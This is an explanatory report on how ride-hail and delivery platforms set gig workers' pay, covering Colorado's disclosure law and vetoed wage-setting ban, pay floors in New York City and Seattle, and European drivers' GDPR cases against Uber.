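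Other companies may use similar systems. In slides from November 2024, Chen, Luo and Yuan list Uber, Bolt, DoorDash, Deliveroo and several others as examples of platforms with "preferential assignments or bonuses for completing many trips". That category is too broad to show which platforms rank drivers by past hours.

Platform X was also unusually open with its drivers, who could look up the score and the rule. By contrast, the California driver Domingo could only guess whether Uber was passing him over as he waited for one last ride. Publishing the rule did not weaken Platform X's control over drivers' schedules, because a reward for working at night can only persuade drivers who know about it.

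Only about 1% of drivers used more than one platform on any given day, so most of those who disliked the rule could not easily replace lost trips through a rival app.

The app also didn't show drivers how much money priority was worth. Buchholz suggests that a platform may prefer to vary assignments rather than pay rates because different rates would reveal price signals that assignments hide. A driver deciding whether to work on Friday night could calculate the points exactly, but couldn't tell whether they were worth having without knowing what drivers with other scores were earning.

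## Colorado's disclosure law and its vetoed ban

Drivers in Colorado could not see one another's earnings, so a drivers' union pooled their records while pressing the state to regulate ride-hail pay. The legislature later passed a 2024 law requiring companies to show drivers and passengers how they split each fare. In 2026 it passed a bill that would have banned much of the pay that algorithms set using data about workers, but the governor vetoed it.

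### Pooling trip records

The union had already tried and failed to pass a transparency bill in 2023. Some organizers blamed a lack of data, because the companies' lobbyists could cite internal figures and the union could not. To fill that gap, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built a tool with the union, described in *FairFare* (2025). They work together as the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, the group whose records Kala used.

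Union members had complained about misleading bonus offers. But an offer disappears after 15 to 30 seconds, and taking a screenshot of each one is laborious, and dangerous while driving. So the researchers and the union settled on the take rate, which is easier to measure but cannot show whether two drivers get different offers for the same trip.

They still needed to know what passengers paid. The researchers proposed a flyer with a code that passengers could scan to report their fare, but drivers feared a complaint about it could get them removed from the app. FairFare instead uses Argyle, a commercial service that retrieves pay records from workers' online accounts. Once a driver has logged in and consented, Argyle copies their whole trip history and updates it daily. Two researchers checked the data by taking several trips together, one driving and one riding, and Argyle's figures matched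 what both saw in the app. Lyft's records did not include the passenger's price, so the study covers only Uber.

For each trip, FairFare calculates:

**take rate = platform fees / (passenger's price − tips) × 100**

The union recruited 45 drivers, whose records cover 76,625 trips between January 2017 and November 2024. The Common Sense Institute, a think tank, estimates that Colorado has about 34,900 ride-hail drivers, so the sample is roughly one driver in 775.

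The average passenger paid $24.71. Uber took $7.44 of this, and the driver got $13.60 in base pay and $2.82 in tips. Calacci and colleagues report an average take rate of 30%, but $7.44 is 34% of the average price before tips. They may have averaged the trips' percentages, which gives a cheap trip as much weight as an expensive one, or left the tips in the price. They also dropped trips on which Uber's fee was negative, for example because the passenger had a discount. This makes the average take rate look higher.

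The weekly take rate peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022, then fell to about 24% in 2024 before rising again. Sherman's single driver saw almost the reverse, with Uber's share rising between 2022 and the end of 2024. Neither sample is large enough to show which pattern was more common. The Colorado researchers could not tell when Uber dropped the rate card there, so their figures do not show how upfront pricing affected the take rate.

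Calacci and colleagues conclude that Uber keeps a larger share of surge fares, but the average take rate was nearly the same, at 31% on surge trips and 30% on all trips. The most common take rate differed more, at about 39% on surge trips and 27% on others. Passengers paid about $6 more for surge trips, while drivers' base pay was only 20 cents higher. That comparison may understate what drivers earned from surges, because Uber's fee, base pay and tips leave about $3 of the average surge fare unaccounted for, and some of that may be surge pay that the records list separately.

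Before seeing their own figures, drivers guessed that Uber took 55% of their fares. It actually took 33%, which was still more than the 21% they considered fair.

Two union officials told the researchers that the data gave them "a clearer picture of what to debate" and helped them argue for transparency. Organizers found individual trips with take rates of 80% or more especially useful, while averages were less striking in a campaign. The researchers say they cannot trace any particular phrase in the law to FairFare. One researcher also worked part-time for the union, and the team acknowledges that the officials may have been reluctant to criticize a partner. FairFare probably helped the organizers negotiate, but there is no good evidence that the bill would have failed without it.

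The dataset has since grown. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy's *Revolutionizing Rideshare*, more than 800 drivers now take part.

### What the 2024 law makes companies show

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed *Senate Bill 24-075* on 5 June 2024. Its main disclosure rules took effect on 1 February 2025.

| Who gets the information | When | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
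| Driver | With each offer | Pay before tips, distance and direction to the destination, estimated miles and minutes including the pickup, and any tip already promised |
| Driver | After each trip | What the passenger paid, what the driver gets and the tip |
| Driver | At least monthly | Pay, bonuses and tips, with the time and miles spent waiting, driving to pickups and carrying passengers |
| Passenger | Before the app asks for a tip | The price and the driver's pay |
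| State | Every six months from August 2026 | Details of one trip in 1,000, and each driver's total pay, miles, and time on pickups and trips |

The monthly statement lets drivers work out their hourly pay with standby time included, which British drivers called "the real line". The state cannot do the same calculation because companies must report the miles each driver covers on standby, but not the hours.

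The reports to the state are also poorly suited to detecting individualized pay. They omit refused offers and acceptance rates. A driver who completes 130 trips a month, the average in Kala's data, makes 780 in six months, so the one-in-1,000 sample will often include none of that driver's trips. The totals for each driver list bonuses separately, which could show how unevenly a company distributes them, but they don't show what it offered to drivers who missed their targets.

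The Observatory had wanted more disclosure. In *Building on Colorado's Success*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, its researchers call for regular public reports that also cover how companies use algorithms to manage drivers. Companies object that this would expose trade secrets. The researchers answer that a company can publish a decision's inputs and outputs without publishing the formula. They estimate that Chicago's public ride-hail data costs about $65,000 a year, plus $35,000 to set up.

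The law also bars a company from restricting a driver's access to ride offers, support or preferred areas as punishment for turning down trips. That list does not include pay, so the rule might not stop a company from making lower offers to drivers who accept every trip.

The rule also allows some rewards that resemble rewards for accepting offers. For example, according to the Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics' *Interpretive Notice & Formal Opinion (“INFO”) #23B* (2025), a company may not reserve its best customer support for drivers who accept at least 90% of offers, but it may reserve it for drivers who completed 100 rides in three months. By the same reasoning, a company could probably give frequent drivers priority in dispatch, as Platform X did.

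### Uber's lawsuit and the missing results

Uber took part in the legislative process but sued three weeks before the main rules took effect, arguing that they violated its right to free speech. On 31 January 2025, Judge Daniel Domenico refused to block the rules, according to Colorado Politics' *Federal judge rejects Uber’s challenge, lets rideshare disclosure law take effect* (2025).

Mila Rostain, a Harvard law student, summarizes Uber's arguments on the labour blog OnLabor. Uber said that showing its fee on a single trip would mislead passengers, because fees vary and an unusually high one would anger people for no good reason. It also objected to having to use smaller type for any mention of costs such as insurance. The objection about type size has some force, and the judge suggested that the rules on timing and emphasis might be a substantial burden. The objection about variable fees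 is weaker, because Uber chose to let its share vary from trip to trip and passengers see the low fees as well as the high ones.

Uber also stopped letting passengers tip during the ride, telling the Denver newspaper Westword that the fare is not final until the trip ends. The law does not require this, only that passengers see the split before the app asks for a tip. Rostain reports that Uber also stopped letting drivers with high enough acceptance rates choose a preferred area. The law did require a change here, because Uber could no longer withhold the option from drivers who refused trips, but Uber could have offered it to everyone. Many drivers saw its removal as retaliation. Westword reports that Lyft and Co-op Colorado, a driver-owned app, complied with the new rules.

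In November 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Uber Settles Challenge to Colorado Driver Pay Disclosure Law* (2025) reported that Uber and the state had settled without disclosing the terms. Three days after Uber asked the court to dismiss the case, the labour division issued its revised guidance, which lets companies allow tips during or before a ride if they first show the expected split. The guidance addresses one of Uber's complaints, but the timing alone does not show that it was part of the settlement.

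There is still no evidence that disclosure changed pay, take rates or drivers' choices. The published FairFare records end before the rules took effect. Uber claimed that the law had reduced tipping, but Rostain writes that the company cited no data. Some drivers reported bigger tips. The Observatory's researchers are studying tips and said in 2025 that the effect "remains to be seen". They could also compare Colorado drivers' pay before and after February 2025 with pay in other states, since drivers across the country now contribute records.

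Disclosure may have only a small effect. Rostain gives the example of a passenger who pays $70 for a 35-mile trip and learns that the driver gets $25. The driver sees the $70 only afterwards, when it is too late to refuse the trip. Seeing it earlier might not help much. In the five-driver example, a driver with a limit of $8 who learns that the trip is worth $19 must still choose between the platform's offer and nothing.

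Disclosure could raise pay indirectly if passengers tip more or switch to an app that gives drivers a larger share. It could also help drivers decide what to demand collectively. But the FairFare survey suggests that drivers who think Uber takes 55% may become less angry when they learn that it takes 33%.

### A ban with an unusual definition

The second bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1210* (2026), covered both the prices companies charge consumers and the wages they pay workers. The legislature gave it final approval on 7 May 2026.

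Its central term is "surveillance data", meaning data that a company gets by observing a person or making inferences about them, and that relates to their personal characteristics, online behaviour or biometrics. Online behaviour includes habits, preferences and financial circumstances that a company detects electronically. Data about a group the person belongs to also counts.

A company engages in "individualized wage setting" if it uses an algorithm that analyses such data to set a worker's pay. The algorithm must be a "substantial factor" in the offer, which the bill defines as more than trivial or incidental. Wages include bonuses and "task assignments that have a direct impact on earnings", so the ban would have applied to dispatch as well as pay rates. It would also have covered gig drivers whether or not they count as employees.

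This definition does not require that workers receive different pay. Suppose Uber estimates from past refusals that 60% of Denver drivers will take an airport trip for $12, then offers $12 to every driver nearby. That is dynamic pay, because everyone gets the same offer. But the algorithm has analysed drivers' recorded behaviour to set a wage, so the bill, read literally, could ban it.

The bill does not clearly separate dynamic from individualized pay. It explicitly allows consumer prices to vary with distance, time, or supply and demand, but has no matching clause for wages. A court might have inferred from the word "individualized" that the ban covered only pay that differs between workers, and the attorney general could have clarified this through rules.

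The ban did not cover pay reviews needed to comply with equal-pay laws or decisions not to hire someone new. A company could also individualize wages if it could prove that it met two conditions. First, it had to base them solely on data directly related to the worker's seniority or the tasks the worker was hired to do, including performance and bringing in new business. Second, it had to tell workers in plain language what data the algorithm considers and how.

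Companies using these algorithms would also have had to publish procedures for workers to find out which data went into a particular wage and to correct mistakes. A driver offered $11 for a trip that a colleague saw at $13 could have asked whether acceptance history played a part, which the phone tests could not show. The procedures would have let workers challenge the accuracy of the data but not the fairness of the wage, so a driver whose record correctly showed that he accepts nearly every offer would have had nothing to correct.

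### Three practices under the two measures

The bill's effect is easier to judge from particular practices. The verdicts below are readings of the text, since no court has interpreted it.

| Practice | 2024 disclosure law | Vetoed bill |
|---|---|---|
| A lower offer to a driver who rarely refuses | Not clearly covered | Probably banned |
| A bonus tied to past hours | Not banned | Allowed if it rewards work under a disclosed rule |
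| Priority in dispatch | Banned if it punishes refusals | Probably allowed if drivers earn it through work under a disclosed rule |

A driver's record of accepting and refusing offers is behaviour observed through the app, so using it to lower an offer fits the ban closely. The company's best defence would be that acceptance is a measure of performance. That argument would be odd, since the company would be paying less for better performance, but the bill does not require higher pay for better performance.

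The disclosure condition would require the company to tell drivers that accepting too readily lowers their offers, which would give them a reason to refuse more. In Kala's model, sorting drivers is much less profitable when they anticipate it. So even if a court accepted the performance argument, the duty to disclose might remove much of the company's gain from sorting.

Whether the ban would allow a bonus depends on how the company uses data on hours worked. A published bonus for everyone who worked 40 hours last week would probably be legal, because it is tied to work done. But suppose an algorithm predicts from one driver's falling hours that she is about to quit, and the company offers her $150 while a loyal driver gets $50 for the same number of rides. The company is then using her hours to guess what it takes to keep her. That guess has little to do with seniority or performance, so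 her bonus would probably be illegal, even though it would raise her pay.

The bill's exception would probably have covered Platform X's dispatch score, which rewarded time spent carrying passengers under a formula that drivers could see, even though the score gave flexible drivers fewer trips per hour. The bill would have been stricter about what Domingo suspected in California, that the app was holding back his last ride before a bonus, because being one ride short of a bonus is neither seniority nor poor performance.

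### Was the bill too broad?

Polis vetoed the bill on 2 June 2026. In the letter quoted by The Colorado Sun (2026), he complained that it would capture "any technology that incidentally influences a price or wage amount". The bill in fact excludes incidental factors, but its "more than incidental" threshold is low enough that an algorithm could meet it while changing an offer only slightly.

Polis's main objection was that the bill would punish lower prices as well as higher ones. The privacy group EPIC replied in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) that the bill exempted a long list of discounts. The exemptions did include loyalty schemes, student and senior prices, and refunds after a complaint. Colorado Politics (2026) quotes Polis as taking "little comfort" in the state deciding which discounts are acceptable. Familiar discounts were safe, but a shop that used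 browsing history to send one hesitant customer an unadvertised coupon might have broken the law.

Polis said much less about pay in his published objections, though the same argument applies to it. In the five-driver example, rough sorting lowers pay for two drivers but raises it for a third and gives a fourth work. A ban would protect the first two and hurt the third and fourth. Lawmakers could reasonably choose this, because sorting leaves the drivers worse off as a group. In *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis* (2026), a letter urging the veto, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that the bill could cover ordinary "compensation tools". The missing exemption for supply and demand supports that view better than Polis's remarks about discounts do.

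A narrower bill could have met much of this criticism by defining individualized pay as different offers for the same job at the same time, and expressly allowing differences for pickup distance and local demand. Another model is Maryland's grocery law, which bans surveillance pricing that raises prices for shoppers, according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026). A wage version would ban using personal data to lower a worker's pay. But it would need a standard rate to measure reductions against, and Uber has stopped publishing one.

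Polis also called the bill redundant because of an AI law he had just signed. He signed that law, SB26-189, on 14 May, and it covers employment decisions from 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado Governor signed Act concerning the use of automated decision-making technology* (2026). That description leaves unclear whether the law covers pay. Coverage of gig work is especially doubtful because a driver may not count as an employee, and a $12 offer for one trip may not count as a "consequential" decision.

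Even if the law covers such offers, it would not replace the ban. Polis says the law requires companies and other organizations to tell people when AI plays a part in important decisions about them. Uber drivers already know that an algorithm sets their pay, whereas the vetoed bill would have limited which data the algorithm could use.

### Other states

The law firm Baker Botts called the bill the country's first such ban when the legislature passed it (*Colorado Pioneers First-in-Nation Ban on "Surveillance Pricing" and Algorithmic Wage Setting*). If that is right, the veto left the United States without a state ban on individualized pay as of June 2026. It is less clear whether any state enacted one in the following six months. Colorado Newsline lists related proposals in New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but describes them as covering surveillance pricing, which does not necessarily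 include wages.

Maryland's 2026 law covers only grocery prices. The American Economic Liberties Project, which supported Colorado's bill, says the Maryland law has a loophole for customers who consent. California's 2026 workplace laws concern employers' use of software more generally. New York City and Seattle instead set minimum pay for app-based work, whatever data the company uses.

Colorado may try again, since Polis is in his last year as governor and The Colorado Sun reports that Democrats have promised to bring back some of the vetoed ideas in 2027. The final votes were 41 to 23 in the House and 19 to 15 in the Senate, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026), so a similar bill could pass again if the new legislature has a comparable majority.

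## Pay floors in New York City and Seattle

Colorado's vetoed bill would have limited the data a company could use to set pay. A pay floor instead sets a minimum and lets the company use any data to set pay above it. New York City has had a floor for ride-hail trips since February 2019, and both New York and Seattle have since added floors for delivery work.

### How New York's formula pays for waiting

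New York's floor works like a rate card that companies may exceed but not undercut. The per-mile part covers the cost of the car and the per-minute part covers the driver's time. Drivers also spend time and miles between passengers, so the city divides each part by a utilization rate:

**minimum pay = (mile rate × trip miles ÷ distance utilization) + (minute rate × trip minutes ÷ time utilization)**

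The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) sets time utilization at 53.3% and distance utilization at 68.5%. New York counts only time and miles with a passenger in the car, not the drive to the pickup, so these rates are not comparable with the British ones.

The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Minimum High-Volume For-Hire Driver Pay Rates to Increase 3.36%* (2026) gives the rates for an ordinary car since 1 March 2026 as $1.283 a mile and 68.1 cents a minute, including an adjustment for utilization. For a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes, the driver must get at least $9.62 for distance and $20.43 for time, or $30.05 in total. Without the utilization adjustment, the minimum would be about $17.48. The other $12.57 pays for the 26 minutes an average driver spends, and the 3.5 miles they drive, without a passenger for every trip of this size.

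The formula guarantees pay for each trip rather than each hour, so a driver's minimum hourly pay depends on how much of the time they have a passenger. A driver who has a passenger 53.3% of the time makes at least $21.78 in time pay per logged-in hour, while one who has a passenger 40% of the time may make as little as $16.34.

The original formula used lower rates and a single utilization rate of 58%. According to *Regulating TNCs* (2019), its target was $17.22 an hour after expenses, which the city treated as equivalent to its $15 minimum wage because drivers pay extra payroll taxes and get no paid time off.

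Splitting the utilization rate in two lowered minimum pay for fast trips and raised it for slow ones. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Pay Rates* shows that in August 2025 the minimum fell from $1.414 to $1.241 a mile but rose from 60.5 to 65.9 cents a minute. As a result, the minimum fell for any trip averaging more than about 19 miles an hour.

### Why companies locked drivers out

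The original rule gave companies a strong reason to keep measured utilization above 53%. If it stayed there for a year, they could continue using 58% in the formula. If it fell below 53%, the city would use the actual figure, so a drop from 53% to 52.9% would have raised the minimum for every trip by almost 10%.

The city hoped companies would respond by taking on fewer new drivers, but logging off waiting drivers is quicker. If ten drivers are logged in for an hour and carry passengers for a combined five hours, utilization is 50%. Logging off one idle driver raises utilization to 56% without any extra trips.

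The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission found that companies restricted access in this way in 2019 and again in 2024, sometimes mid-shift, while continuing to sign up new drivers over the years. Some drivers reported losing nearly half their income, according to the commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026).

Lockouts can still benefit the drivers who stay on. In a simulation of a minimum wage for drivers in *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (2025), lockouts raised the platform's profits and the remaining drivers' earnings, but many other drivers lost their work and service for passengers got worse.

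In June 2025 New York City ended the automatic recalculation, which removed much of the motive for lockouts. Companies can still lock drivers out, but they must give 72 hours' notice before keeping a driver off the app for a day, and they must let a driver who has logged on stay available for at least 16 hours. The fine is $500 per violation.

The platform doesn't need to give notice to a driver who has broken its policies, including by refusing too many trips. This weakens the driver's position, since refusing trips is the main way to hold out for higher pay. Colorado's 2024 law forbids penalizing drivers for refusing trips.

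### Pay, fares and trips

In *New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard*, Koustas, Parrott and Reich (2020) studied nearly 500 million trips from before and after the floor took effect. The table shows driver pay before expenses.

| Average | June 2018 | June 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's pay per trip | $14.87 | $16.20 | +8.9% |
| Driver's pay per hour, including waiting | $28.27 | $30.75 | +8.8% |
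| Driver's pay per week | $918 | $994 | +8.2% |
| Company's commission | 15% | 12.5% | −2.5 points |
| Passenger's wait | 5.8 minutes | 4.8 minutes | −18% |

Hourly pay rose as much as pay per trip, so longer waits did not cancel the increase. Pay per trip rose most, by 15.4%, in the middle of weekdays, when it had been lowest. Fares rose by 5.9%, and companies absorbed part of the cost by taking a smaller commission.

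The number of trips also kept growing, and from April to December 2019 it was 5.9% higher than a year earlier. Over the same period, trips grew 3.6% in Chicago and 8.3% in Seattle, neither of which then had a pay floor for ride-hail drivers.

Other changes took effect around the same time as the floor. The city had capped the number of ride-hail vehicles in August 2018, a $2.75 congestion charge on many Manhattan trips began one day after the floor, and Uber and Lyft stopped accepting new drivers in April 2019. Koustas and colleagues acknowledge that their figures show the combined effect of the floor and these changes. Fares also rose in Chicago, so the floor may not explain all of the increase in New York. Parrott and Reich had written the favourable evaluation that the city commissioned before adopting the floor, so they had an interest in the outcome.

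The cap on vehicles is still in place. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission counted 103,618 licensed for-hire vehicles in early 2026, 14% fewer than in August 2019. Uber and Lyft trips rose by 4.9% in the year to December 2025, to 22.1 million a month. Drivers' median weekly earnings ranged from about $1,100 to $1,400 before expenses, roughly the same range as since 2021. That range is too wide to show whether pay kept up with prices.

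### Seattle's floor for each delivery

Since 13 January 2024, Seattle has required delivery companies to pay a minimum for each job. In the first year, the minimum was 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile, or $5, whichever was more. Workers had to be paid at least $11.02 before tips for a 20-minute, 3-mile delivery. They are paid from when they accept an order until they complete it. The city set the per-minute rate above its minimum wage to compensate for waiting between orders, but a company pays nothing extra if its workers wait longer.

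An, Garin and Kovak (*Delivering Higher Pay?*, 2025) tested the effects with records from Gridwise, an app that gig workers use to track their earnings. They compared drivers who had worked in and around Seattle before the law with drivers elsewhere in Washington State, from five months before the change to six months after. The table covers frequent drivers, who had made more than about 20 deliveries a month.

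| Frequent Seattle drivers | Average before | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay per delivery | $4.88 | +$4.09 |
| Tips per delivery | $5.13 | −$1.51 |
| Total pay per delivery, including bonuses and adjustments | $10.37 | +$3.56 |
| Deliveries per month | 106 | −16 |
| Wait between deliveries | 6.9 minutes | +5.4 minutes |
| Total monthly earnings | $1,072 | +$28 |

About half of these drivers' deliveries had been outside the city, where the floor did not apply. Average base pay on deliveries in Seattle rose from $5.37 to $12.52.

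Monthly earnings rose in the first month, but the gain then disappeared. The average effect was a gain of $28, with a 95% range from a loss of about $83 to a gain of about $139, so the study rules out a large increase in monthly earnings but not a modest one. Less frequent drivers gained about $23 a month, which was also too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The companies' response caused part of the loss. DoorDash, Instacart and Uber Eats added a fee of about $5 to Seattle orders, and Instacart and Uber Eats stopped letting customers there tip at checkout. An and colleagues calculate that monthly earnings would have risen if tips per delivery had held steady. They suggest that companies may have made these changes partly to turn drivers against the law. If so, tips might fall less under a floor that companies accepted as permanent.

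The study found no clear change in hours worked, but its figures are consistent with a rise in hourly pay. Deliveries per hour fell from 1.98 to about 1.64, while total pay per delivery rose from $10.37 to about $13.93. Multiplying the two gives roughly $22.90 an hour before expenses, up from $20.50. This estimate is rough because drivers contribute unequally to the averages.

The city's own evaluation looks more favourable. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Seattle’s App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report* (2026) covers all 92,801 people who worked for the five largest companies in the first 18 months. They averaged $15.98 an hour online after expenses, or $19.98 with tips and bonuses. The office compares the $15.98 with an outside estimate of as little as $3.17 before the law. This exaggerates the gain because it leaves out tips, which used to make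 up almost half of workers' pay.

DoorDash and the city also disagree about orders. According to KUOW's *Seattle says gig workers are earning more since 2022 minimum pay law*, the company says the law led to nearly a million fewer orders, while the city found that customers were ordering more. Both could be right, because the city's figures begin two days after the law took effect. They show orders recovering from an early dip, but not whether orders returned to their previous level.

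### How new drivers can cancel a raise

Suppose 100 drivers share 200 deliveries an hour that pay $10 each, so each driver earns $20 an hour. The city then sets a floor of $14 per delivery, and higher prices reduce orders to 180 an hour. The same 100 drivers would each earn $25.20 an hour.

But if anyone can sign up, and similar work elsewhere pays $20 an hour, more drivers will join. Once there are 126, each makes about 1.4 deliveries an hour and earns $20 again. They are paid more per delivery but spend more of the hour waiting.

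Limiting the number of drivers to 100 would keep their earnings higher than before, unless orders fell below about 143 an hour. In the model that An and colleagues use, a floor on each task therefore raises earnings only if something limits the entry of new drivers and demand doesn't fall too much.

Their evidence that new drivers entered the market is suggestive. Within three months of the law, newcomers were making most of the Seattle deliveries in the Gridwise data, while elsewhere in the state existing drivers still made twice as many as newcomers. But relative to the size of each market, newcomers' deliveries grew almost identically in both places. Seattle may therefore have attracted no more newcomers than usual, and the usual number may have been enough to leave existing drivers with less work as orders fell. The city's later data also suggest that drivers kept entering. Between the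 first halves of 2024 and 2025, active worker accounts grew by 12.9% but completed orders by only 3.2%.

Under New York's delivery pay floor, by contrast, companies must pay for at least part of the time workers spend waiting. The rate is now $22.13 an hour, according to *'Really Precarious'* (Lebowitz, 2026). To avoid paying for idle time when too many people log on, companies began scheduling shifts instead of letting workers log on whenever they liked.

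James Parrott argues in the Center for New York City Affairs' *How New York Improved Worker Earnings* that this explains why New York's floor worked better than Seattle's. Base pay in New York rose from $7.08 an hour in early 2022 to $21.04 in mid-2025, and unproductive waiting fell by three-quarters. The number of people making deliveries fell from 76,000 just before the floor to 70,000 in late 2025, although orders were growing quickly.

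Chamber of Progress (2026), an industry group whose members include DoorDash and Uber, says New York's policy locked out 28,000 workers. That is far more than the net fall of 6,000, but the net figure would not count workers who lost access and were replaced. New York's floor clearly raised pay for those who kept working, partly at the expense of people who could no longer work when they wanted. Seattle's law instead gives workers a right to access the app and protects them from penalties for refusing offers.

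### A floor or a ban?

In the earlier example, the five drivers had limits of $8, $10, $12, $14 and $16, and each trip was worth $19 to the platform. The table compares a pay floor with a ban on paying drivers different amounts. Without the ban, the platform uses its knowledge of each driver's limit to pay that limit or the floor, whichever is higher.

| Rule | Offers | Drivers working | Platform profit | Worker surplus | Total gain |
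|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $8, $10, $12, $14, $16 | 5 | $35 | $0 | $35 |
| $12 floor | $12, $12, $12, $14, $16 | 5 | $29 | $6 | $35 |
| Ban on differing pay | $12 to all | 3 | $21 | $6 | $27 |
| $14 floor | $14, $14, $14, $14, $16 | 5 | $23 | $12 | $35 |
| Ban and $14 floor | $14 to all | 4 | $20 | $12 | $32 |

The $12 floor gives workers the same surplus as the ban. It also lets the platform hire the fourth and fifth drivers at their limits without raising anyone else's pay. In this example, the floor leaves no driver worse off than the ban does, and the platform makes $8 more.

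This depends on choosing the right floor. At $10, worker surplus would be only $2, and above $19 there would be no trips. Real trips also differ in value, so a $12 floor would rule out a trip worth $11. Under a ban, the platform could still offer $8 for that trip, and the first driver would accept.

A floor also doesn't limit pay differences above it. About half of trips in New York already paid at least the minimum before the city introduced its floor. On such trips, a company could still offer one driver less than another.

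In the example, every driver gets one trip, nobody waits, and no new drivers join. In practice, offering $12 to someone who would accept $8 may attract other drivers who would also accept low pay, and longer waits can then cancel out the $4 gain, as in the delivery example. A ban has the same weakness, because some drivers would still earn more than the least they would accept.

Worker surplus also doesn't account for how unpredictable pay is. A driver with rent due may prefer a steady $150 a day to an average of $160 that sometimes drops to $80. A pay floor rules out the worst offers, but it doesn't guarantee a number of trips, and in New York it gave companies a reason to make drivers' hours less predictable. Under a ban, two drivers would see the same offer for a trip, but that offer could still change from one minute to the next.

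Some drivers will also object to a company estimating how badly they need money, whatever it pays them. A pay floor doesn't address that objection, since the platform in the example still knows each driver's limit. A company that can't lower a driver's rate can still use the driver's record to decide who gets the next trip. Colorado's vetoed bill would have restricted this practice. New York's 2018 evaluation of its proposed floor suggested allocating trips based on records of how long drivers work, as one way for companies to raise utilization.

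## European rights to see and contest automated pay decisions

A pay floor does not affect the records a platform keeps on its drivers. European drivers have sought those records, mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Britain kept a version of the law after leaving the EU.

Drivers have used two rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 lets people demand a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, which is how the Oxford researchers got the records for their audit. Article 22 protects people from fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if the person explicitly consents, a law allows it, or a contract with the person makes it necessary. In cases of consent or contract, the person can demand that a human intervene and can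 contest the decision.

When a decision falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 15 also entitles the person affected to meaningful information about its logic. Drivers' right to an explanation of their pay therefore depends largely on whether Article 22 covers pay offers. Uber prices each trip automatically, so the harder question is whether a £12 offer "significantly" affects a driver who can refuse it.

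### The Amsterdam rulings

British drivers, backed by the App Drivers and Couriers Union, sued Uber in Amsterdam, where its European business is based. The union wanted drivers to pool their data in a trust that could help them bargain. It complained that Uber was deliberately blocking this (Fortune, 2020). Drivers also sued Ola, an Indian ride-hail company that then operated in Britain.

The first rulings, in March 2021, were mixed. The district court found that Ola used a fully automated system to dock drivers' pay. According to the UK Human Rights Blog (2021), the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said he knew of no earlier case in which a court had found workers subject to automated decisions under Article 22. But the court rejected the drivers' argument that Uber's system for matching them with passengers affected them significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

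On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a broader view in cases against Uber and Ola, finding that assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers could all be automated decisions under Article 22, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of one Uber case lists requests for information about upfront pricing, average ratings and "batched matching", in which Uber pairs a group of drivers with a group of passengers at once. WageIndicator also reports that Ola's drivers asked about job allocation, a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile". The court ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' personal data and profiling in upfront pricing.

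Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the companies could not use trade secrecy to withhold information needed to explain a decision. That seems right, since a company can tell a driver which facts affected an offer without handing over its code. In a February 2025 judgment on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the individual's.

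The April 2023 orders gave drivers a right to information but did not make upfront pricing illegal or change anyone's pay. The information was slow to arrive. In October 2023, the court found that Uber had not complied with its ruling on two dismissed drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French privacy regulator CNIL, notes that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly.

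Uber's public explanations of pay are still too broad for a driver to work out how many pounds the destination added to an offer, or whether past refusals added any.

### The claim against dynamic pay

In November 2025, Worker Info Exchange International, the campaign organization behind the current case, sent Uber a formal legal demand to stop using AI to set pay, according to ETUC's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025). The organization also wanted a return to transparent pay-setting with human monitoring, according to Digital Watch's *Legal action targets Uber AI pay model*. The collective claim that followed in September 2026 covers about 241,000 drivers in the EU and Britain, the Irish Examiner reports.

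WIE International's *Participation Agreement* with drivers alleges that Uber breached the GDPR by making automated decisions on pay and job allocation that violate Article 22, using drivers' data to train its algorithms without their consent, and sending their data to the United States without proper safeguards. The Dutch regulator had already fined Uber €290 million over data transfers, but the complaint about transfers has little to do with how Uber sets pay.

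Uber rejects the allegations and says it calculates fares from real-time information about the trip, not from a driver's past behaviour. If that is true, Uber could argue that its algorithm makes a decision about the trip rather than the driver, which would weaken the Article 22 claim on pay. That argument would be harder to make against the claim on job allocation, because assigning a job means choosing between drivers.

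The complaint about training data could succeed even if Uber offers every driver the same amount, because a company that learns from past refusals what most drivers will accept has still used personal data to set pay. That use may not require consent, since the GDPR also allows companies to process personal data on other grounds.

Uber may also argue that its contracts with drivers make automation necessary, because no human could price every trip in a few seconds. The drivers can reply that Uber managed for years with a rate card. But a computer also calculated fares under the rate card, so automation alone can't make the new system unlawful. The drivers have a better case against the profiling and the lack of an explanation.

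Drivers seeking compensation will find it difficult to prove how much pay they lost. TaxiPoint reports that Oxera, a consultancy hired by Worker Info Exchange International, estimated an average loss of £5,300 a year for affected British drivers and €7,500 for affected Dutch drivers. Oxera also estimated a loss of £3.44 an hour, so the British figure implies about 1,540 hours of work a year, or 30 a week, and a part-time driver would have lost much less.

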